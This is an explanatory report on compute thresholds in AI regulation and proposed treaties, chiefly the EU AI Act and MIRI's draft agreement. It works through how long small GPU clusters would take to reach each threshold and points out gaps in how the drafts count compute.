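# Training-compute thresholds for AI and how long small clusters take to reach them

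## What is training compute, and what sets how fast a cluster accumulates it?

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that can have a fractional part. Training a small language model today takes roughly 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP (10^22 is a one followed by 22 zeros), and training the largest models takes well over 10^25. Lawmakers and treaty drafters have begun to use training compute to decide which models to regulate. They set a threshold, and developers who train a model above it take on legal duties. The strictest proposals would ban training such models.

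Compute adds up over time, so even a handful of chips will pass any training-compute threshold if they run long enough. This matters most for outright bans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and leave groups of up to 16 high-end AI chips unmonitored. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI. They expect the limit on chips to make an illegally large run on unmonitored hardware "infeasibly slow". Checking this requires calculating how fast such a group of chips accumulates compute.

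Thresholds are set on training compute rather than on capabilities mostly because a developer has to plan and pay for the compute before there is a model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that outsiders such as cloud providers can potentially check the figure without seeing proprietary information, and that compute rises with cost, so a threshold applies mainly to the best-funded developers. Compute also rises with capability, but the study suggests that this correlation has weakened as developers gain more from synthetic data and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (quoted by the law firm Slaughter and May in *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*),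 but uses it as the best option for now.

### An amount and a speed

Training thresholds are set in FLOP, which measure the total amount of computation, much as a car's odometer shows the kilometres driven. Chip specifications are given in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is a speed, like the reading on the speedometer. Multiplying the speed by the running time gives the amount, so a chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 operations in a day.

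The abbreviations FLOPS and FLOPs are easy to confuse because the first is a speed and the second is an amount. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that the computers in a US government pilot programme for AI researchers had a combined speed of 3.77 exaFLOPS, and that the programme had allocated 3.2 yottaFLOPs to AI projects. Exa means 10^18 and yotta 10^24, so the allocation was equivalent to about ten days of all the machines running at full speed. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead* discusses a claim that used "flops" for both the speed of the brain and the total compute used to train the language model GPT-3. The commenter points out that GPT-3's figure, around 10^23, could only be an amount, because the fastest supercomputer in the world managed about 10^18 FLOP/s.

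### Counting from the model

There are two ways to estimate how much compute a training run took. One starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, counting a token again each time the model trains on it.

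The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training uses per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* divides this work, for each layer of the network, into finding how the error depends on the layer's parameters and finding how it depends on the layer's inputs, which is needed to work out the changes to earlier layers. Each of these calculations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4, for a total of 6. Updating the parameters adds few FLOP by comparison, because developers update them only once per large batch of tokens.

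In its guidelines for model providers under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The formula is a rule of thumb for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so for them N should count only the parameters used for each token. The formula also omits the computation that grows with the length of the text the model reads at once, which the Commission treats as negligible for large models.

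### Counting from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the theoretical maximum in the chip's specifications. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for useful training arithmetic. *Estimation*, the methods page for Epoch AI's database of AI models, puts it at around 30–50% for large training runs. The same page estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. At a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

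The two methods should agree, and public figures for the larger model in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need* make it possible to check. The paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Epoch AI counts the model's operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP for 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each. The short formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 with all 213 million parameters. That is too high because about 62 million of them are in lookup tables, which involve no arithmetic. Without them, the formula gives 6.8 × 10^18.

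The hardware estimate starts from the 2017 paper's report of three and a half days of training on eight Nvidia P100 chips, each capable of about 9.5 trillion FLOP/s in the 32-bit arithmetic usual at the time. At full utilisation, the chips would have performed 2.3 × 10^19 operations. At 30% utilisation the estimate is 6.9 × 10^18, almost exactly the layer-by-layer count, but at 50% it is 1.15 × 10^19, which is 65% above that count. The close match therefore depends partly on the choice of 30%, and any error in the assumed utilisation causes a proportional error in the estimate. This is why Epoch prefers to count operations whenever it has the details.

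The two formulas seem to disagree on one of the European Commission's own examples. A model with about a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the other formula, the model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens to reach that total, three times the largest dataset anywhere else in the Commission's list. The chips may have run far below 50% utilisation, or the reported hours may have included other work. Either way, the hardware estimate looks several times too high, and the guidelines ask providers for estimates accurate to within 30%.

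People disagree about training compute partly because they count different things. Under the same guidelines, a developer who generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. Developers do not count failed experiments or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (distillation). They may also leave out calculations that chips repeat because they discarded the intermediate results to save memory. The definition of utilisation includes the word "useful" to exclude this repeated work, so a chip can be busy all day and still have a utilisation well below 100%.

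### Chips and number formats

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which consists of a huge number of independent multiply-and-add steps, and an accelerator carries out thousands of them at once. The Nvidia H100 is the usual standard for comparison, and it normally comes in servers with four or eight chips.

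An accelerator has a peak speed for each number format. FP16 and its variant BF16 use 16 bits to represent each number, FP8 uses 8, and FP4 uses 4. Formats with fewer bits are faster because the wires and memory that carry one 16-bit number can carry two 8-bit numbers in the same time, and because multiplying shorter numbers takes less circuitry. Chip designers have therefore usually made peak speed double each time the number of bits halves. But fewer bits also make the numbers less precise, and using too few risks spoiling the training.

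The speeds Nvidia lists for the H100 are double the chip's peak speeds for ordinary training. Its specifications give 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8, but both figures assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when half of a model's parameters are zero in a regular pattern. The listed speeds include the skipped multiplications. Epoch considers the feature relevant only to running finished models, since ordinary training uses all the parameters. According to a footnote in an earlier datasheet from Nvidia (2024), the speeds are half as high without sparsity. The H100's peaks for training are therefore about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats and 1,979 trillion in FP8, the same number that the specifications list for FP16.

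Nvidia's tables for its newer chips mix the two conventions, and give some speeds for a board of eight chips and others for a single chip. The figures below are all per chip and without sparsity.

| Chip | 16-bit (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 (trillion FLOP/s) | FP4 (trillion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none listed |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 |
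| Rubin (preliminary) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 |

The B200's speed doubles each time the number format is halved, from 16-bit to FP8 to FP4. The B300 is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, because Nvidia tuned its circuits for FP4 at the expense of other formats, as Tom's Hardware explains in *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*. Rubin, which Nvidia is now bringing into full production, is more than four times as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit. Doubling was a design convention, which Nvidia has dropped now that its customers care most about the short formats.

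### Why real training runs below peak

Memory is one reason. Each second, the H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes from its memory and perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations, so it has to do about 295 operations on every byte it reads to stay fully used. Large matrix multiplications reach this ratio because each number is used in many products, but many of the smaller steps between them do not. Switching to FP8 doubles the speed of the arithmetic but not of the memory, which makes it harder to keep the chip fully used during any step that still handles its data in 16 bits.

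When a model is spread over several chips, each chip also regularly needs results that another has just computed, and the links between servers are much slower than the memory inside a chip. Some work does not divide evenly, so part of a chip idles while the rest finishes. Epoch thinks even a single chip is very unlikely to get above 75% of its peak.

On the engineering blog of AMD, a competitor of Nvidia, Ben Sander (October 2026) distinguishes between a chip's theoretical peak speed, the highest speed it can sustain on matrix multiplications of various sizes, and the speed it typically attains. The hardware formula requires the last of these. At 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format, one H100 adds about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP to a training run each day.

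### H100-equivalents and the score behind them

A rule that limits the size of a cluster needs a common unit for different chips. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one H100, which they round to 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. They also express it as a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, without sparsity) × (bits per number)

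The 2 is there because a multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so the score is the speed in trillions of FLOP/s times the format's length in bits. For the H100 in FP16, that gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. In FP8 the speed doubles and the length halves, so the score stays the same, at 1,980 × 8 = 15,840. On any chip that follows the doubling rule, choosing another format does not change the score.

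For the newest chips the score does depend on the format:

| Chip | TPP in 16-bit | TPP in FP8 | TPP in FP4 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | 15,840 | none | 1 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 2.3 or 3.4 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 4.0 or 8.8 |

MIRI's definition does not specify which format to use when the scores differ. Under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, an owner could keep three Rubin chips undeclared if the 16-bit score applies, but only one if the FP8 score applies. Using the highest score would be the cautious reading and would be easy to write into the text.

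A second difficulty remains even on the H100, where the scores agree, because TPP adjusts for the length of the numbers and the usual ways of counting training compute do not. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and Epoch AI makes no adjustment in its database. MIRI's draft uses the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, which for 8-bit training is the plain total. A developer who moves from 16-bit to FP8 therefore keeps the same number of H100-equivalents but can approach a training threshold up to twice as fast. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit and 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in FP8.

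## Which compute thresholds exist or have been proposed?

Governments today apply thresholds between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP. A developer who passes one must document, test or report on the model, but may continue training. Proposals for outright bans cover a wider range. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid adding more than 10^23 FLOP to an existing model, while the most permissive proposal would allow training up to 10^27 FLOP. The table lists both kinds of threshold in order of size.

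| Training compute (FLOP) | Instrument | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft agreement, Monitored Threshold | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring | Proposal |
| 10^23 | MIRI's draft agreement, post-training limit | Ban on larger post-training runs | Proposal |
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines on the AI Act | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Duties in force since August 2025; the figure is non-binding guidance |
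| 10^23 | US Executive Order 14110, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^24 | MIRI's draft agreement, Strict Threshold | Ban on training | Proposal |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | European Commission guidelines, for modifying another company's systemic-risk model when its compute is unknown | The modifier takes on a provider's duties | Non-binding guidance |
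| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Notification, safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports; a published safety framework for large companies | In force since January 2026 |
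| 10^26 | US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing as a condition of deployment | Bill, introduced in September 2025 |
| 10^27 | Anthony Aguirre's proposed cap | Ban on training | Proposal |

### The EU's two thresholds

The lower EU figure helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose AI. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly this much compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a qualifying model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish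 a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to a comparison of the two versions in Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the figure to 10^23 because its examples below that level were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. The final figure is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can fall inside it with less than 10^23.

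The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the Act itself. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these requirements. According to Scher and colleagues, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, the first of them GPT-4.

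A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins. Providers can then argue that their model is not among the most advanced. This argument should become easier to make as the best models improve, because the standard for comparison rises while the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because it considers safeguards part of the provider's obligations anyway. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

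The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change this number, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission must still adjust it when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by inspecting models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI take effect in stages until August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

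### What the EU counts

Under the guidelines, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts toward the 10^23 threshold. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider adds up all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Evaluations do not count, and neither does the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. If a developer merges several models into one, the compute used for each of them counts.

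The Commission excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell such data apart from other public data. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 on generating synthetic data and 0.3 × 10^24 on fine-tuning. The total is 1.08 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would apparently fall to 9.3 × 10^24 and the presumption would no longer apply. This difference is smaller than the 30% error that the Commission allows in estimates, so cases this close to the threshold will be hard to settle by calculation anyway.

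Later training by the same provider counts toward the same total for as long as the model exists, so a provider who starts below 10^25 FLOP has to keep counting after release. A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If it does not know the original figure and cannot be expected to estimate it, it can use a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a systemic-risk model, as Slaughter and May explain. Even above the one-third threshold, a company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document the changes and the new data.

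### The American figure of 10^26

In the United States, the 10^26-operation threshold first appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training models with more compute than that had to tell the federal government about their plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. The order also required reports on computing clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or more than 6,000 times the size of the largest cluster that MIRI's proposal would let owners leave undeclared. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

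California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers of models above it must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The count is cumulative, as in the EU, and includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

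Both the executive order and SB 53 refer to "integer or floating-point operations". Including integers closes a small gap, because many AI chips can also multiply whole numbers, and a developer who found a way to do most of the training in an integer format could argue that a limit on floating-point operations did not apply. The AI Act and MIRI's draft mention only floating-point operations.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set stricter requirements at the same 10^26 threshold. Developers would have to put their systems through a Department of Energy testing programme and could not deploy them without complying, though they could still train them.

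### The training limits in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft is an agreement between the United States and China that other countries could join later. Below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week under favourable assumptions, developers could train without permission. Above it, the country hosting the training would have to report the run in advance to the agreement's technical body, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. US and Chinese inspectors would then both have to approve the run in writing, on site. Developers could use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying capabilities.

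The draft bans training above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, as long as it oversees the training.

A separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, meaning any training run that follows a model's pre-training. The draft also puts all further training of models that predate the agreement in this category, and those models are the main reason for the separate limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the developers of many of them have released the parameters. A treaty can't recall parameters that people have already downloaded, but it can forbid those people from using a lot of compute to improve the models.

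MIRI describes all these numbers as guesses that need further study. The technical body could propose new ones, and its director could change them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. The draft treats exceeding the limits without authorisation as an attempt to build superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, states could respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and, as a last resort, with narrowly targeted cyber or military operations.

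### The cluster limit, and a change to it

The draft would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. When MIRI published the text in November 2025, this limit applied only to computing speed. The current text adds a limit on the memory attached to the chips, set at 1,280 GB (the memory of 16 H100s), to hinder training spread over several small clusters. A cluster that exceeds either limit would have to be declared. MIRI's May 2026 summary mentions only the 16 H100-equivalents, but *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses both limits to calculate the largest cluster an owner could leave unregistered.

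Both limits allow the same number of H100s, which have 80 GB each. For newer chips, the memory limit is often tighter. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 141 GB of memory, so an owner could keep only nine undeclared instead of 16. The B300 has up to 288 GB, so an owner could keep only four, compared with seven if only its 16-bit speed counted. The memory limit removes some of the uncertainty about which number format to use for the H100-equivalent, but not for Rubin, where the speed limit is tighter in every format.

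The draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their owner has networked them to run workloads together, or if the connections between their servers total more than 25 gigabits per second. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore have to be declared even if no cable joined them. Parshall points out that nobody can enforce the 25-gigabit figure when the chips are sold, and so considers a range of network speeds when estimating what an evader could do.

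A cluster below the limit does not have to be declared, but the training thresholds still apply to it. An owner of 16 undeclared H100s who trains a model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP without a report or approval breaks the agreement, but no inspector would be present to detect the violation.

### What MIRI's draft counts

The draft counts either the plain total of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Low-precision operations therefore count in full, and 10^24 operations in FP8 reach the Strict Threshold. Operations in formats longer than 16 bits count for more. The draft gives no conversion rates, but if they scale with bit length, as in the TPP score, each 32-bit operation counts double and 5 × 10^23 of them reach the threshold.

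MIRI's definition of a training run covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other process that optimises a model's parameters. It also includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, which involve training many versions of a model to find the best settings. The EU would exclude much of that work as experimentation. The EU may be stricter about synthetic data, because MIRI's definition does not mention data generation, and producing text with a finished model does not by itself optimise any parameters.

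The EU's rules and MIRI's draft differ most on further training of an existing model. Suppose a company takes another company's model, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and trains it with another 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU's rules, the company does not become the model's provider, because it used less than one-third of the original training compute. Under MIRI's draft, the same training would use 90 times the post-training limit.

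But MIRI's limits apply to each training run, and the draft has no explicit rule for adding successive runs together. A developer could stop just short of 10^22 FLOP, save the model, and start a new run from the saved copy. A little over a hundred such runs would bring the total to 10^24, and none of them would be large enough to require a report. An authority could reply that they are all one "computational process" and thus one run, which is surely the intent, but stating this in the text would be safer. The draft could count compute cumulatively, as the AI Act and SB 53 do. This matters especially for small clusters, because their owners would have to train for a long time and could easily split the work into separate runs.

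### Other proposed bans

An earlier draft treaty set thresholds at 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP, the upper one matching MIRI's. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. Sixteen H100s could not reach that cap in any practical amount of time. Small undeclared clusters are a concern under MIRI's proposal because it would stop training at a level that dozens of existing models have already passed.

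A ban can define the systems it prohibits without a compute threshold. The published summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, defines them by their capabilities.

All of these bans remain proposals. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 both allow a developer who meets their requirements to train a model with any amount of compute.

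## How long does a small cluster take to reach each threshold?

Sixteen Nvidia H100s, the largest H100 cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave undeclared, need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. Both estimates are MIRI's own, and anyone can check them by rearranging the hardware formula for training compute:

time = threshold ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

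When peak speed is in FLOP/s, the formula gives the training time in seconds. Dividing by 86,400 converts this to days. The formula assumes that every chip works on the training run day and night. If the cluster is idle a tenth of the time, a two-year run takes 81 days longer.

CSET did the same division in 2024 for the computers in the US pilot programme. Those computers, working together on nothing else, would have needed about 64 days to train GPT-4 and 153 days to train Google's Gemini Ultra. CSET assumed full utilisation, which it warned hardware almost never reaches. At 50% utilisation, both times would double.

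### MIRI's estimate, step by step

Scher and colleagues assume that the H100s train in FP8 at 50% utilisation, which they describe as "realistic but optimistic". One H100 has an FP8 peak of 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so the speed of the whole cluster is:

16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s

Dividing MIRI's two main thresholds by this speed gives the two estimates:

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

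10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63.2 million seconds ≈ 731 days, or two years

Training time is proportional to compute, so the cluster needs 73 days for 10^23 FLOP, 20 years for 10^25 and 200 years for 10^26. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 would take 2,000 years.

MIRI assumes that an H100 runs at half its FP8 peak, which is the same as its full 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. The speed of an H100 cluster is therefore its number of chips times 989 trillion FLOP/s. Each chip adds about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, two and a half times as much as it would in a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation.

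With 16 H100s, an owner can pass the Monitored Threshold in a week and the post-training limit in under eleven weeks, but passing the Strict Threshold takes 730 days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls a run of that length "unprecedentedly long". The notes to the draft agreement call it "somewhat impractical" in one place and "infeasibly slow" in another. "Somewhat impractical" fits better, because two years is a long time to wait for a model but plenty of projects take longer.

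A small cluster can reach only one of the thresholds now in force, the European Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 FLOP. Its chips would wear out long before it reached 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP and that training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. On 16 H100s, these runs would have taken about six and ten years. CSET's estimate for GPT-4 implies about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 42 years on the same cluster.

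### Larger and smaller clusters

Doubling the number of chips halves the time needed to reach a threshold. The table uses MIRI's assumptions of FP8 and 50% utilisation and varies only the cluster size.

| H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 days | 146 days | 4 years | 40 years | 400 years |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
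| 64 | 44 hours | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 256 | 11 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days | 15 months | 12.5 years |
| 1,024 | 2.7 hours | 27 hours | 11 days | 114 days | 3.1 years |

MIRI's draft would require the owners of the three larger clusters to declare them, so those rows apply to someone who hides a cluster or splits it up. Going from 64 H100s to 256 cuts the time needed to reach the Strict Threshold from six months, an ordinary length for a training project, to six or seven weeks. Reaching the EU's 10^25 threshold is practical only with around a thousand chips, which would still need more than three years to reach 10^26.

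A single H100 reaches the Monitored Threshold in 117 days. MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists would not exceed it by accident, and the calculation supports that choice. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. A home computer would therefore have to train one model continuously for about one to three years, even if it used its hardware as efficiently as MIRI assumes for the H100s. But anyone who buys a single H100 and leaves it running can break the reporting rule within four months.

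These times are for the SXM version of the H100, which plugs into a special server board and is the version MIRI uses to define an H100-equivalent. Nvidia also sells the H100 as a PCIe card for ordinary servers, with an FP8 peak about a quarter lower, at 1,513 trillion FLOP/s without sparsity. Sixteen of these cards would take 2.6 years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The draft's speed limit alone would let an owner keep 20 of them undeclared, but each card has 80 GB of memory, so the memory limit allows only 16. The two versions are easy to confuse. CSET equated its 3.77 exaFLOPS with roughly 5,000 H100s, which is correct for the PCIe card, but only about 3,800 SXM H100s would be needed to match that speed.

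### Changing the number format and utilisation

MIRI's estimate of two years depends on both FP8 precision and 50% utilisation. The next table varies these assumptions but keeps the 16 H100s and the threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

| Number format | Utilisation | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 50% | 2 years |
| FP8 | 40% | 2.5 years |
| FP8 | 30% | 3.3 years |
| 16-bit | 50% | 4 years |
| 16-bit | 40% | 5 years |
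| 16-bit | 30% | 6.7 years |

Switching from FP8 to a 16-bit format doubles the time, and lowering utilisation from 50% to 40% adds a quarter. The slowest combination here takes more than three times as long as MIRI's estimate, so the result depends heavily on whether small clusters can attain 50% utilisation in FP8. Even at their full theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take one year in FP8, so no improvement in software could get the time below that.

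These assumptions matter much less in practice for the lower thresholds, because the wait is manageable either way. In a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation, the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in 18 days instead of seven, and 10^23 FLOP in six months instead of two and a half.

Even the people who run the chips may not know their utilisation well. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of existing large models, uses the hardware formula to estimate compute for the EU's AI Act. One short stage ran on 16 B200s for 10,674 seconds. At a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, the estimate is 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. The larger of the two Thomson models took about 88,000 B200-hours in all. At 30% utilisation throughout, its total would be around 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The developers instead used utilisation measured while training the smaller model and estimated 4.6 ×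 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much.

Seven B200s, about the most that would fit under MIRI's limit on speed, would take 17 months to supply those 88,000 chip-hours. By the lower estimate, they would then be a fifth of the way to the Strict Threshold and would reach it after 6.7 years in total. By the higher estimate, they would be nearly halfway there and would reach it after 3.1 years in total. An inspector who found the cluster's logs would know exactly how long the chips had run, but could still be unsure whether the run had crossed a threshold.

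### Newer chips under the same limit

Newer chips are faster, but an owner can keep fewer of them. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents corresponds to a total processing performance (TPP) of 253,184, and dividing this by the number of bits in a format gives the fastest permitted speed in trillions of FLOP/s. The time formula then no longer needs to mention a particular chip:

time = threshold × bits per number ÷ (TPP limit × 10^12 × utilisation)

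At 50% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the limit needs four years to reach 10^24 FLOP in a 16-bit format, two years in FP8 and one year in FP4. H100s have no FP4 mode, so a cluster of them within the limit needs at least two years. B200s do have an FP4 mode, and seven of them have a combined TPP of 252,000, just under the limit, and an FP4 peak of 6.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, they would reach the Strict Threshold in 367 days.

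One year is the best case for such a cluster. It assumes that all the training arithmetic can run in FP4 without degrading the model, and that the chips can sustain 50% utilisation although FP4 makes it even harder for memory to supply numbers fast enough. If the same seven B200s train in FP8, they take two years, as the 16 H100s do.

Using the whole allowance is also slightly awkward. Nvidia sells B200s in servers of eight, which Parshall counts as about 18 H100-equivalents, so an owner would have to remove a chip to stay within the rules. The memory limit permits seven chips only if each has no more than 182 GB. It allows only four B300s, which would take about 14 months in FP4, so the limit cancels the advantage of their faster FP4 circuits.

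The one-year bound holds only if regulators count each chip at its highest TPP score. MIRI's definition leaves this open, and for Nvidia's new Rubin chip it makes a large difference:

| Cluster | Format, at 50% utilisation | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | FP8 | 2 years |
| 7 B200s | FP8 | 2 years |
| 7 B200s | FP4 | 1 year |
| 4 B300s | FP4 | 14 months |
| 1 Rubin (highest score applies) | FP4 | 22 months |
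| 3 Rubins (16-bit score applies) | FP8 | 15 months |
| 3 Rubins (16-bit score applies) | FP4 | 7 months |

With three Rubins, an owner could perhaps reach the Strict Threshold in seven months. The same caution applies to the FP4 figure as to the one for the B200s, but the FP8 figure does not depend on FP4 and is well under two years.

### How the counting rule changes the answer

The times above fall as the number format gets shorter because MIRI's draft adjusts its cluster limit for the length of the numbers but counts every short-format operation in full toward its training thresholds.

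If the drafters instead weighted each operation by its length, an FP8 operation would count as half of a 16-bit one. The 16 H100s would still perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second, but only 7.9 × 10^15 would count, so they would take four years instead of two to reach the Strict Threshold. A cluster at the limit would also take four years in FP4, because the weighting in the threshold would cancel the weighting in the cluster limit.

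The weighting would be tidier, but it would not slow anyone down. The owner's chips would work at the same speed, and at the end of the four years they would have performed 2 × 10^24 FP8 operations instead of 10^24. The weighting would permit a training run twice as big in FP8 and four times as big in FP4. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much an operation in a short format contributes to a model compared with a 16-bit one. If FP8 training works about as well per operation as 16-bit training, the weighting would give FP8 users a larger allowance for no good reason. MIRI's choice to use whichever count is higher is more cautious.

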